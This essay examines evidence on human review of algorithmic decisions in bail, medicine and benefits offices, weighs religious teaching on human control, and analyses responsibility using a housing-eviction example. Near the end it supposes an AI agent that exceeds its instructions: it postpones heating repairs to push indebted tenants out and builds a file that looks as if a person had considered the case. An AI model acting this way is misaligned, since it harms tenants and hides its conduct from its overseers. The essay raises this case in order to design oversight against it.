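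Bail is a cleaner test, because the law in some places allows judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of all cases, and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

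Nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers could not just count the judges' mistakes. But chance largely determined which judge heard which case, so lenient judges released defendants similar to those whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the behavior of those released to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They could then estimate what would have happened if the program had released the same share of defendants as each judge did.

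Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the program, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. In a survey, the 10 per cent who did better than the program gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a violent crime while on release.

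The judges who did well had similar backgrounds and experience to the others, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement, so a court could hardly have picked them out in advance. The study also measures hurried judgment, since the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly determined whether the judge at a first hearing saw a program's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing it did not make decisions more accurate. An earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted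 Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. But it found signs that seeing the recommendation made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the program rated as risky.

In Dane County, unlike in the mid-Atlantic city, the program alone did worse than the judge, partly because of its cut-off. Among the cases that the judge decided without help, the program recommended cash bail in about 37 per cent, while the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Most of the program's extra errors were recommendations of bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Angelova and her colleagues removed this difference in bail rates by comparing each judge with a program that released equally many people. A program can therefore rank people well and still recommend badly because its cut-off is too low. Setting the cut-off is the benefits director's decision, not the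 official's.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that judges do not appear to rely on them too much. The evidence is nearly all American and covers only a few tools.

Judges may defer less than radiologists because they are independent and may have aims that the program lacks, but they too defer when a recommendation protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. The benefits official has the same incentive to follow a recommendation to refuse a claim, because if she approves it and it proves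 fraudulent, the mistake is hers alone.

### Two people's standards for one machine

Whether a person and a program do well together depends on what they are compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

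People with a program did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was mostly in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as whether to pay or refuse a claim. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the program, but adding a person made the results worse when the program alone outperformed people.

Human review made a program less accurate in one experiment and more accurate in another with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the program alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the program was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when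 to trust themselves.

Their successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters also tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the numbers may be wrong. A large error is less likely because the results agree with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

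If a religious body holds that a person must decide in any case, the fair comparison is between people advised by a program and people working alone, and the evidence favours letting programs advise them. But anyone who wants to know how much accuracy is lost when a person makes the final decision has to compare advised people with the program alone. That comparison shows a loss where the program is the better judge.

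### Language models as advisers

Trials with language models have mainly studied doctors, who have tended to benefit less than one would expect from the models' own scores. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent, and those with ordinary resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources, so the physicians who had the model made little use of its better answers.

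Doctors did better in later trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 to decide on patients' care scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

Doctors who neglect good advice from a machine may also accept its errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced language model, even when it was wrong. No single instruction, such as "trust it more" or "trust it less", would therefore help everyone.

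Advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions about fine visual details in films, with advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. The advice made them less willing to say they didn't know, even when the experimenters rewarded accuracy. For the benefits official, saying "I don't know" means writing to the warehouse worker for his payslips, and a confident opinion on her screen may stop her from asking. The researchers have not tested whether the effect is as strong with an AI that is usually right.

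These experiments concern advice on one question at a time. An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, would be harder to review. Suppose the office's agent writes to an employer, misreads the reply, calculates the applicant's income from it and drafts a refusal. Every step after the misreading follows correctly from the one before, so an official who checks the arithmetic and the letter will find nothing wrong. To find the error, she would have to read the employer's reply, and nothing in the draft would give her a reason to.

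### Testing the remedies

Reformers often propose that people decide before seeing the machine's advice, and psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make isolated decisions. However, in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which these methods made automation bias worse.

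Deciding before seeing the program's advice also cannot prevent someone from changing a right answer into a wrong one. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for the computer's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. But whether or not the method reduces bias, if the office stores both the official's first decision and her last, an auditor can count how often the program's advice corrected her and how often it misled her.

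Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch the machine's errors. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. If the explanation were that an applicant's declared income does not match the employer's tax filing, an official could open the payslips and see why, but she would have no quick way to check an explanation that the applicant "resembles past fraud cases."

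Studies reach different results on whether explanations help people work with AI. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and programs performed together. In 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but they warn that the comparison cannot establish that the explanations caused the gain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. It also describes a proposal to replace the single recommendation with evidence for and against each possible outcome. For a benefits claim, the screen might show a tax filing as a reason to refuse and payslips as a reason to pay, and the official would have to weigh them.

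Making disagreement easier is a remedy that takes less work, and there is direct evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In the office's ticked-box year, approving a claim took more effort than refusing it. Removing the extra steps would be easy, and an office that declined to do so would be showing that it preferred refusals.

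Accountability has had some success in the laboratory, but its record in real courts is less encouraging. In flight simulations around 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Afterwards they returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Voters punish judges when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely when a defendant is jailed needlessly, so this kind of accountability makes people defer to the program when it is harsh.

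Common sense and much clinical research support lowering reviewers' workload. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, high workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely, and hospitals can reduce the bias but not reliably remove it. This is evidence that pressure does harm, but it does not show how much relieving it would help. More time would not by itself stop a judge from giving too much weight to race or to yesterday's violent case, just as it removed few errors in the invented office with 1,000 cases.

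Dividing a task between people and programs may help more than improving human review. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and her colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and programs in advance, too few to show a clear gain. By 2026, they had enough experiments to find that combinations with some division of labour did better. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

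### The religious rules in light of the evidence

Francis wanted judges to evaluate each case practically, and about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city seems to have done so successfully. These judges used facts about a defendant's life that the program did not have, as a judge might by asking the prisoner seeking home confinement about his mother's spare room. But most of their colleagues used the same freedom badly. Francis's rule protects both groups of judges but doesn't help a court tell them apart.

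The evidence better supports Leo XIV's demand that someone monitor the system, provided that the monitoring covers the reviewers as well as the program. Reviewers' backgrounds reveal little about who overrides well, so a court or benefits office can find out only from a record of results. The Latter-day Saints' promise to test AI outputs would catch a bad program but not a careless reviewer. The evidence supports Leo's request for "informed" oversight and the Rome Call's principle of explainability insofar as reviewers receive information they can check quickly.

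The evangelical signers of 2019 relied on accountability, and the evidence suggests that its effect depends on what people must answer for. An official who answers only for fraud she let through will refuse too many claims, and one who answers only for complaints will probably approve too many. Officials would have to answer for both kinds of error, a point the signers do not discuss. Their belief that a person will answer to God for every decision would cover both, since God would see the honest applicant whom nobody else noticed. No experiment can measure how much that belief changes what officials do.

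Whether the evidence supports the Vatican City State's rule, which keeps AI out of its judges' analysis of facts, depends on the setting. In Dane County, a judge would have decided almost as well without seeing the score, but in the mid-Atlantic city most judges would have done better by following it. A court can't know which case it resembles without testing the program on its own records.

Benanti's proposal that a program refer doubtful cases to people is a form of divided labour, so it has modest support. The bird and hotel experiments suggest that referral helps only if people are better than the program at the cases it refers. People may not be better, since a program may be unsure of a case because it is hard for everyone.

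The Holy See's teaching on weapons requires time for human judgment, a requirement that fits the clinical research on pressure. That research does not establish how many minutes are enough, and the experiments described here did not test soldiers.

### A trial in a benefits office

A benefits office could test these remedies more easily than a court could, because a refused applicant's payslips still exist and someone can use them to check whether the refusal was right. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

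The office could randomly assign whole teams to the same three arrangements as in the study of moral skill (no advice, advice at once, and advice only after the official has recorded a decision). The program would run in the background on every file, so the researchers would also learn how it would have done alone, without letting it refuse anybody. To test the effect of workload, half of the teams in each arrangement would receive 30 files per official each day and half would receive 60.

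Randomising teams rather than files matters because an official who sees the recommendation on every second file soon notices what the program flags, and may start looking for the same things in the other files. This would hide part of the program's effect. The Dane County trial may have this problem, since the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation.

Independent examiners would then recheck a random sample of files without knowing what the program or the official had concluded. They would contact applicants where a document was unclear and correct any wrong refusal before it took effect. Checking only the files on which the official and the program disagreed would miss errors they shared, as when both overlooked the disability certificate on page four and the applicant got too little.

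Studies of human review should mainly report the share of the program's errors that officials corrected and the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly changed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for judging reliance on good and bad advice separately.

Such a trial would be feasible but not small. To detect whether deciding first raises the share of errors that officials catch from 50 to 60 per cent, the researchers would again need about 384 cases in each arrangement, but here each must involve a wrong recommendation. If the program is wrong in 5 per cent of files, they would have to recheck about 7,680 files for each arrangement. At 14 minutes each, this would take one examiner about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year. Differences between officials would further raise the number of cases needed.

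If the program alone made fewer errors than any team, accuracy would not justify leaving the final decision to a human in that office. The religious case for a human decision would remain, because religious writers also ask that someone consider the applicant, be able to show mercy and answer for the result. The Virginia judges who spared young offenders were pursuing something of this kind, but it was scored as a fault in a count of correct predictions. The officials in the trial should therefore record each time they depart from the program out of regard for hardship, and give the reason, so that the researchers can report those cases separately from the errors.

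## What makes a decision a person's own, and which decisions require it

Whether a benefits official who signs a refusal has really made the decision depends on what deciding is. A trial could show whether officials make fewer mistakes than the program, but it couldn't settle that question. Religious writers use four different tests. A decision may be a person's own because she takes the final step, because she understands the reasons, because she has real power to reject the program's recommendation, or because she set the aims and limits beforehand.

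### Four ways to approve an eviction

Suppose a city's housing office has a program that checks rent accounts and recommends evictions. A hospital cleaner owes three months' rent, and the program recommends evicting her. The office could handle the recommendation in four ways.

| Arrangement | Comes last | Understands the reasons | Can refuse | Set the aims and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official signs 60 recommendations a day without opening the files | Yes | No | Only on paper | No |
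| An official reads the file and can explain the recommendation, but her employer forbids her to reject it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An official may reject any recommendation, but her screen shows only the word "evict" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The housing director wrote the conditions for eviction, and the program sends the notices itself | No | Yes, in general | Only by suspending the program | Yes |

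Coming last is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. The last person to act in an eviction is usually the bailiff who changes the locks, and nobody thinks he decided it. A person can also decide without coming last. If the official chose to evict the cleaner and a program then checked her arithmetic, the decision would still be hers. Coming last matters mainly because a refusal at that point can still stop the eviction, so it helps only someone who is able to refuse. Francis worried about machines having "the last word", but he also asked for practical evaluation, so he did not rely on this test alone.

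The test of understanding matches Leo XIV's demand for "informed" oversight. In an example from the philosopher Babushkina, someone must decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, using only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The program has a high success rate, but every wolf in the photographs it learned from stood in snow, so it is detecting snow. Babushkina concludes that a person who decides responsibly with AI has a duty to evaluate the reasons for acting. She also separates deciding from acting, because a person who has not yet acted can still compare the alternatives and change her mind. The official who sees only the word "evict" also has this opportunity before acting, but has no information with which to make the comparison.

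The test of power matches Leo's word "effective" and the Holy See's demand, in its 2026 weapons paper, that people have a real opportunity to refuse. Having a choice is not always enough. If the director orders the official to evict either the cleaner or her neighbour, and threatens to evict both if she won't pick, the official chooses but cannot refuse, and most of the blame belongs to the director. The official who must sign every recommendation is worse off, since she understands exactly what she is doing and can't stop it. It is doubtful that she decides anything, though she can still resign.

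The director has the best claim to have set the aims, and the signers of the 2019 evangelical statement, who care most about who is accountable, could accept her arrangement. But she has never heard of the cleaner, and decided only that people in the cleaner's position should lose their homes. Suppose the cleaner fell behind because the hospital, which the same city runs, lost her timesheets. The director would probably have made an exception if anyone had asked her.

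An official who understands the reasons for the eviction and can refuse therefore comes closest to making the decision her own. Setting the aims makes the policy someone's own, which is separate but also necessary, because an official who understands the file very well may still be applying an unjust policy.

### Control that responds to reasons

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a fuller account. They wrote mainly about weapons, to define the diplomats' phrase "meaningful human control". They start from the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's version of this view, a person is responsible when the process that led to her act is her own and can respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by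 tossing a coin, knowing how a coin works, is still responsible for the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people working with machines. One condition, which they call tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond reliably to the morally relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people behind it, and to behave differently if the facts were different. Suppose the housing program relies on a rent ledger that misses any payment made under the wrong reference number. The cleaner does owe three months' rent, so the recommendation to evict her is correct. But the program would have recommended the same thing if she had paid under the wrong number, so it was right partly by luck.

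The condition they call tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for it. Suppose the engineers know about the reference numbers but assume that officials check payments, while the officials know they will answer for evictions but trust the ledger. Everyone means well, but nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the cleaner could lose her home without anyone having been in control.

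This account reverses the usual ranking of the four arrangements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to act close in time to the result. The director's automatic system could be under meaningful control if she understood its faults, accepted the blame for them and made it respond to cases like the lost timesheets. The official who signs 60 unread files a day might control nothing. They add that designers can make control easier by keeping hard cases away from a system, as a city might give driverless cars their own lanes. A housing office, for example, could let its program act alone only on flats that the tenants have already left.

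The tracing condition is close to the Vatican's demand in *Antiqua et nova* for accountability at every stage, but it is stricter in one way, because naming a responsible person is not enough unless that person understands the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less strict than the Vatican in another way, because they leave open that highly autonomous weapons could one day remain under human control.

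They also concede that control does not make a system good. If a city council wanted to drive out tenants of one ethnic group and bought a program that did so efficiently, the program would respond to the council's reasons and the council would be fully to blame. The account helps identify wrongdoers, but a religious writer would still need a separate argument that the council's aims were wicked.

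### Bearing the weight of a decision

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that avoiding such gaps and deciding correctly may not be enough, because people subject to a grave decision deserve to have it made and conveyed to them by someone who grasps what it means for their lives. Her argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply because they are moral agents. On her view, a program cannot give tenants this respect, even if it treats them all equally.

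Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, who already owe particular duties to their defendants and patients. If a judge announces a program's conclusion without making it her own, she has reported a sentence instead of passing one. A housing official arguably has a similar duty to the cleaner, whose home depends on the official's decision. Leo XIV wants to keep lethal decisions with people because, he says, moral judgment includes recognising the other as a person. Susienka's reasoning is close to his, although she does not argue from religion.

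None of the four tests captures this duty. In the Gospels, Pontius Pilate has the final say over the crucifixion because only he can order it. He knows that the charges come from envy, and he can refuse, since he tells Jesus that he has the power to release him. Yet he washes his hands before the crowd and says he is innocent of Jesus's blood. Some Christians have accepted his plea, and the Ethiopian Orthodox Church venerates him as a saint. But in the Gospel account he disowns a decision that was his by all four tests.

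Susienka thinks the person who hands over such decisions also loses something. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, she argues that people who stop deciding things for their society stop feeling responsible for it. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An official who has to tell a family in person that it must leave might go to the council and argue for a different rule, but a program that sends the notice could not.

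Susienka overstates her case when she writes that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient learns something useful when his doctor says that 30 of every 100 people like him relapse. Her sounder point is that, as with the prisoner's risk score, a finding about similar people is not yet a judgment about the cleaner. It is also hard to check whether anyone has borne the weight of a decision, since an official can appear to deliberate without doing so. An office could at least require whoever approves an eviction to explain it to the tenant face to face. If each meeting took half an hour, nobody could approve more than 16 evictions in an eight-hour day.

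The cleaner might also prefer a correct program to a sympathetic official who makes mistakes. Susienka does not want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, particularly where human judges have a history of bias, and she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option. But she calls it a compromise that involves a real loss. She doubts that giving a person the power to override the program would prevent that loss, because that person will be under pressure to agree with it.

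### Which decisions need a person

No one could take responsibility for every decision a computer makes, so religious writers have proposed four ways to pick out the ones that matter.

Killing is the clearest case of a decision that should be a person's own, since almost everyone agrees that it is grave. But a rule limited to killing would not protect the cleaner, a prisoner hoping for release, or a patient denied treatment that might have spared him pain.

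Leo XIV's encyclical extends the rule to decisions that are "otherwise irreversible". This is attractive because a person who can undo a mistake has less need to prevent it. But some irreversible decisions are trivial, such as when a program deletes a junk email, so the test also needs some measure of the stakes.

Reversible decisions can also do permanent harm. An evicted tenant who wins her appeal may find another family living in her flat. A bank can reverse a loan refusal the next day, but a driver who needed the loan to buy a van may have lost a delivery contract by then, and his lower income will count against him when he next applies.

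Harm can also come from a pattern that no single refusal reveals. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five banks, and every bank wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. If the banks make their mistakes independently, the chance of five refusals is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about one person gets no loan. If the banks all use the same score and cut-off, they refuse the same 10,000 people. Both cases involve 50,000 wrongful refusals, each equally easy to reverse, but in the second case 10,000 people cannot borrow from any of the five banks, and some will never start the business or buy the home they had planned.

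An official reviewing one of these refusals would see someone who could try another bank, so a rule that sends only irreversible decisions to a person would miss the worst of the harm. A regulator who saw all five banks' refusals could find that harm, and might bar banks from sharing a score or require them to give refused applicants a way to correct it. The irreversibility test works better if it covers the whole system as well as each decision.

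Leo's encyclical also names decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation, and an eviction belongs with these. A test based on rights starts from the person affected and what she can demand, so it fits well with contestability. But the test is broad enough to include a speeding fine, which affects a driver's property, even though most people accept automatic cameras as long as they can appeal. The European limit to legal or similarly significant effects helps, but someone still has to decide what is significant. Reputation is hardest to repair by appeal, because a neighbour who heard that the cleaner was a bad tenant may never hear the correction.

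Whether a decision judges someone's character is the most distinctively religious of the four tests. *Antiqua et nova* urges caution about scoring people on their behaviour, and Francis's prisoner was at risk from a judgment about what sort of man he was. A program judges the cleaner in this sense if it classes her as someone who will never pay, but not if it only records that she owes three months' rent.

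But the religious reasons for keeping this judgment from machines also count against giving it to officials. In the First Book of Samuel, God tells the prophet that people look at the outward appearance and only the Lord looks at the heart. The Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic teaching, quotes Hillel's advice not to judge another person until you have stood in his place. Susienka would agree that a machine cannot stand in the cleaner's place, because she thinks compassion depends on a vulnerability that people share and programs lack. But an official who has never missed a rent payment may not be able to do so either. For many decisions, it would be better if nobody judged the tenant's character and the office asked only what she owes and what she can pay.

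Susienka expects the protected areas to include people's liberty, health and relationships, and would leave the exact boundaries to public debate. Neither she nor Leo, in his October speech, mentions housing. One could argue for including the cleaner's eviction by combining the tests. She has a great deal to lose, an appeal may come too late to get her home back, and a fair decision depends on facts about her that a general rule did not foresee. Deleting junk mail meets none of these conditions, and an automatic fine meets few of them unless the driver was speeding to a hospital.

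### Approving a goal

These tests assume that a program produces one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps after a single instruction. Suppose the housing director tells an agent to reduce unpaid rent by a fifth before March and to stay within the law. The agent writes to tenants, proposes repayment plans, books visits and files eviction notices. It takes 4,000 steps in a week, including the notice to the cleaner.

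The director set the aim, but she did not act last, she does not know the reasons for this notice, and she can refuse it only if she hears about it in time. Whether approving the goal counts as deciding to evict the cleaner depends partly on what the goal contained. In the Second Book of Samuel, King David writes to his commander to put Uriah where the fighting is fiercest and then fall back, so that Uriah will die. Enemy soldiers kill him, but the prophet Nathan tells David that he killed Uriah with their sword. In the Talmud, the sage Shammai cites Nathan's words to argue that whoever sends another person to kill is liable. Because David approved the death itself, his absence from the battle makes little difference.

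The director approved only a percentage. Evictions were a foreseeable means of reaching it, so she must answer for not ruling them out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would compare her to a drunk driver, who cannot drive responsibly at the time of the crash but is to blame because she chose to drink. But the director's responsibility does not show that she made this decision, just as the driver's blame does not show that she decided to hit a particular pedestrian.

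An agent that exceeds its instructions is a harder case. Suppose it can also reschedule repairs, and it begins to postpone heating repairs for tenants in debt because they move out sooner when their heating stays broken. Nobody approved this, and the director may reasonably not have thought to forbid it. She could have chosen the goal carefully without deciding anything about the heating.

Religious authors have said little about whether a person who approves a goal has also decided what follows from it. Leo insisted in October that machines are tools and not persons, which bears on who must answer for what they do. Francis expected programs to communicate directly with one another, but he did not say what a person would then have to approve. Radanliev treats the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure brought to life to protect a community, as an early picture of delegated power, because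 it obeys only under certain conditions and a person can override it. He asks what authority someone gave such figures, how a person could stop them, and where things went wrong. In one legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague stops his golem every Friday before the Sabbath. The override works, but it depends on him remembering to use it, and the golem runs wild the week he forgets.

The director could ask to approve every step. At 30 seconds each, 4,000 steps would take her 33 hours, and she would soon be approving steps without reading them. She could instead require the agent to stop before any step that is hard to undo or affects a tenant's rights. If 12 of the steps were eviction notices, she could spend half an hour on each and finish in six hours. Irreversibility and rights are more useful for deciding where the agent must wait than as general tests of what a machine may do.

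This would stop the eviction notices but not the postponed repairs, because each postponement looks minor and anyone could rebook the visit. An agent could also settle the cleaner's case before it reaches a stopping point, by sending her letters in a language she reads poorly and then recording that she did not reply. The file would look as if a person had considered everything. As with the loans, someone has to look at the whole series of steps, and the director could have a colleague follow a few tenants' cases from the first letter to the last.

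### People, rules and machines as delegates

A critic can object that people delegated decisions long before computers existed. The director has never met most of the tenants whose evictions her staff approve. Governments also delegate decisions to rules, as in English law, which has long required courts to evict many private tenants once their arrears reach a fixed level, almost regardless of the reason. If a council may let an official or a formula decide whether the cleaner is evicted, it is unclear why it may not let a program decide.

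The Bible approves of delegating to people. In Exodus, Moses judges every dispute from morning to evening, until his father-in-law, Jethro, warns that he will wear himself out. Jethro tells him to appoint capable and honest men who hate bribes, and to keep only the hard cases. If Moses passes a quarrel over a sheep to one of these judges, the decision moves to another person. That person still hears both neighbours, and they can ask him why he ruled as he did.

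A program can't take over a decision in that sense. The Talmud relates that the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him. When the man did not answer, Rabbi Zeira told him to return to dust. Today's language models do answer, and a model could explain fluently why the cleaner should go. But it would not have to live with having said so, and it could probably argue just as well for letting her stay if asked. Susienka grants that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings but denies that they can take responsibility. Even if they could, she adds, they would lack the obligations that people have to one another.

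Delegating to a rule is a closer comparison, because nobody considers the individual case under a rigid rule either. Neither a rule nor a program can be held to account. But legislators debated the English rule in public and can repeal it, and a tenant can read it and know how much she must pay to keep her home. A program that only applied such a published rule would add little to the wrong, if there is one, and a religious writer who accepts the rule has no good reason to reject the program. The objection to a learned score is stronger, because no legislator chose its conditions and the cleaner cannot find out which of them she failed.

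An agent given a goal is more like a human deputy than a rule, because it chooses its own means. If the director had told an arrears manager to cut unpaid rent by a fifth, the manager too might have thought of leaving the heating broken. But he would have known that it was cruel, and the tenants could have demanded that he explain himself. He could also have told the director that she could not meet her target without evicting people who did not deserve it.
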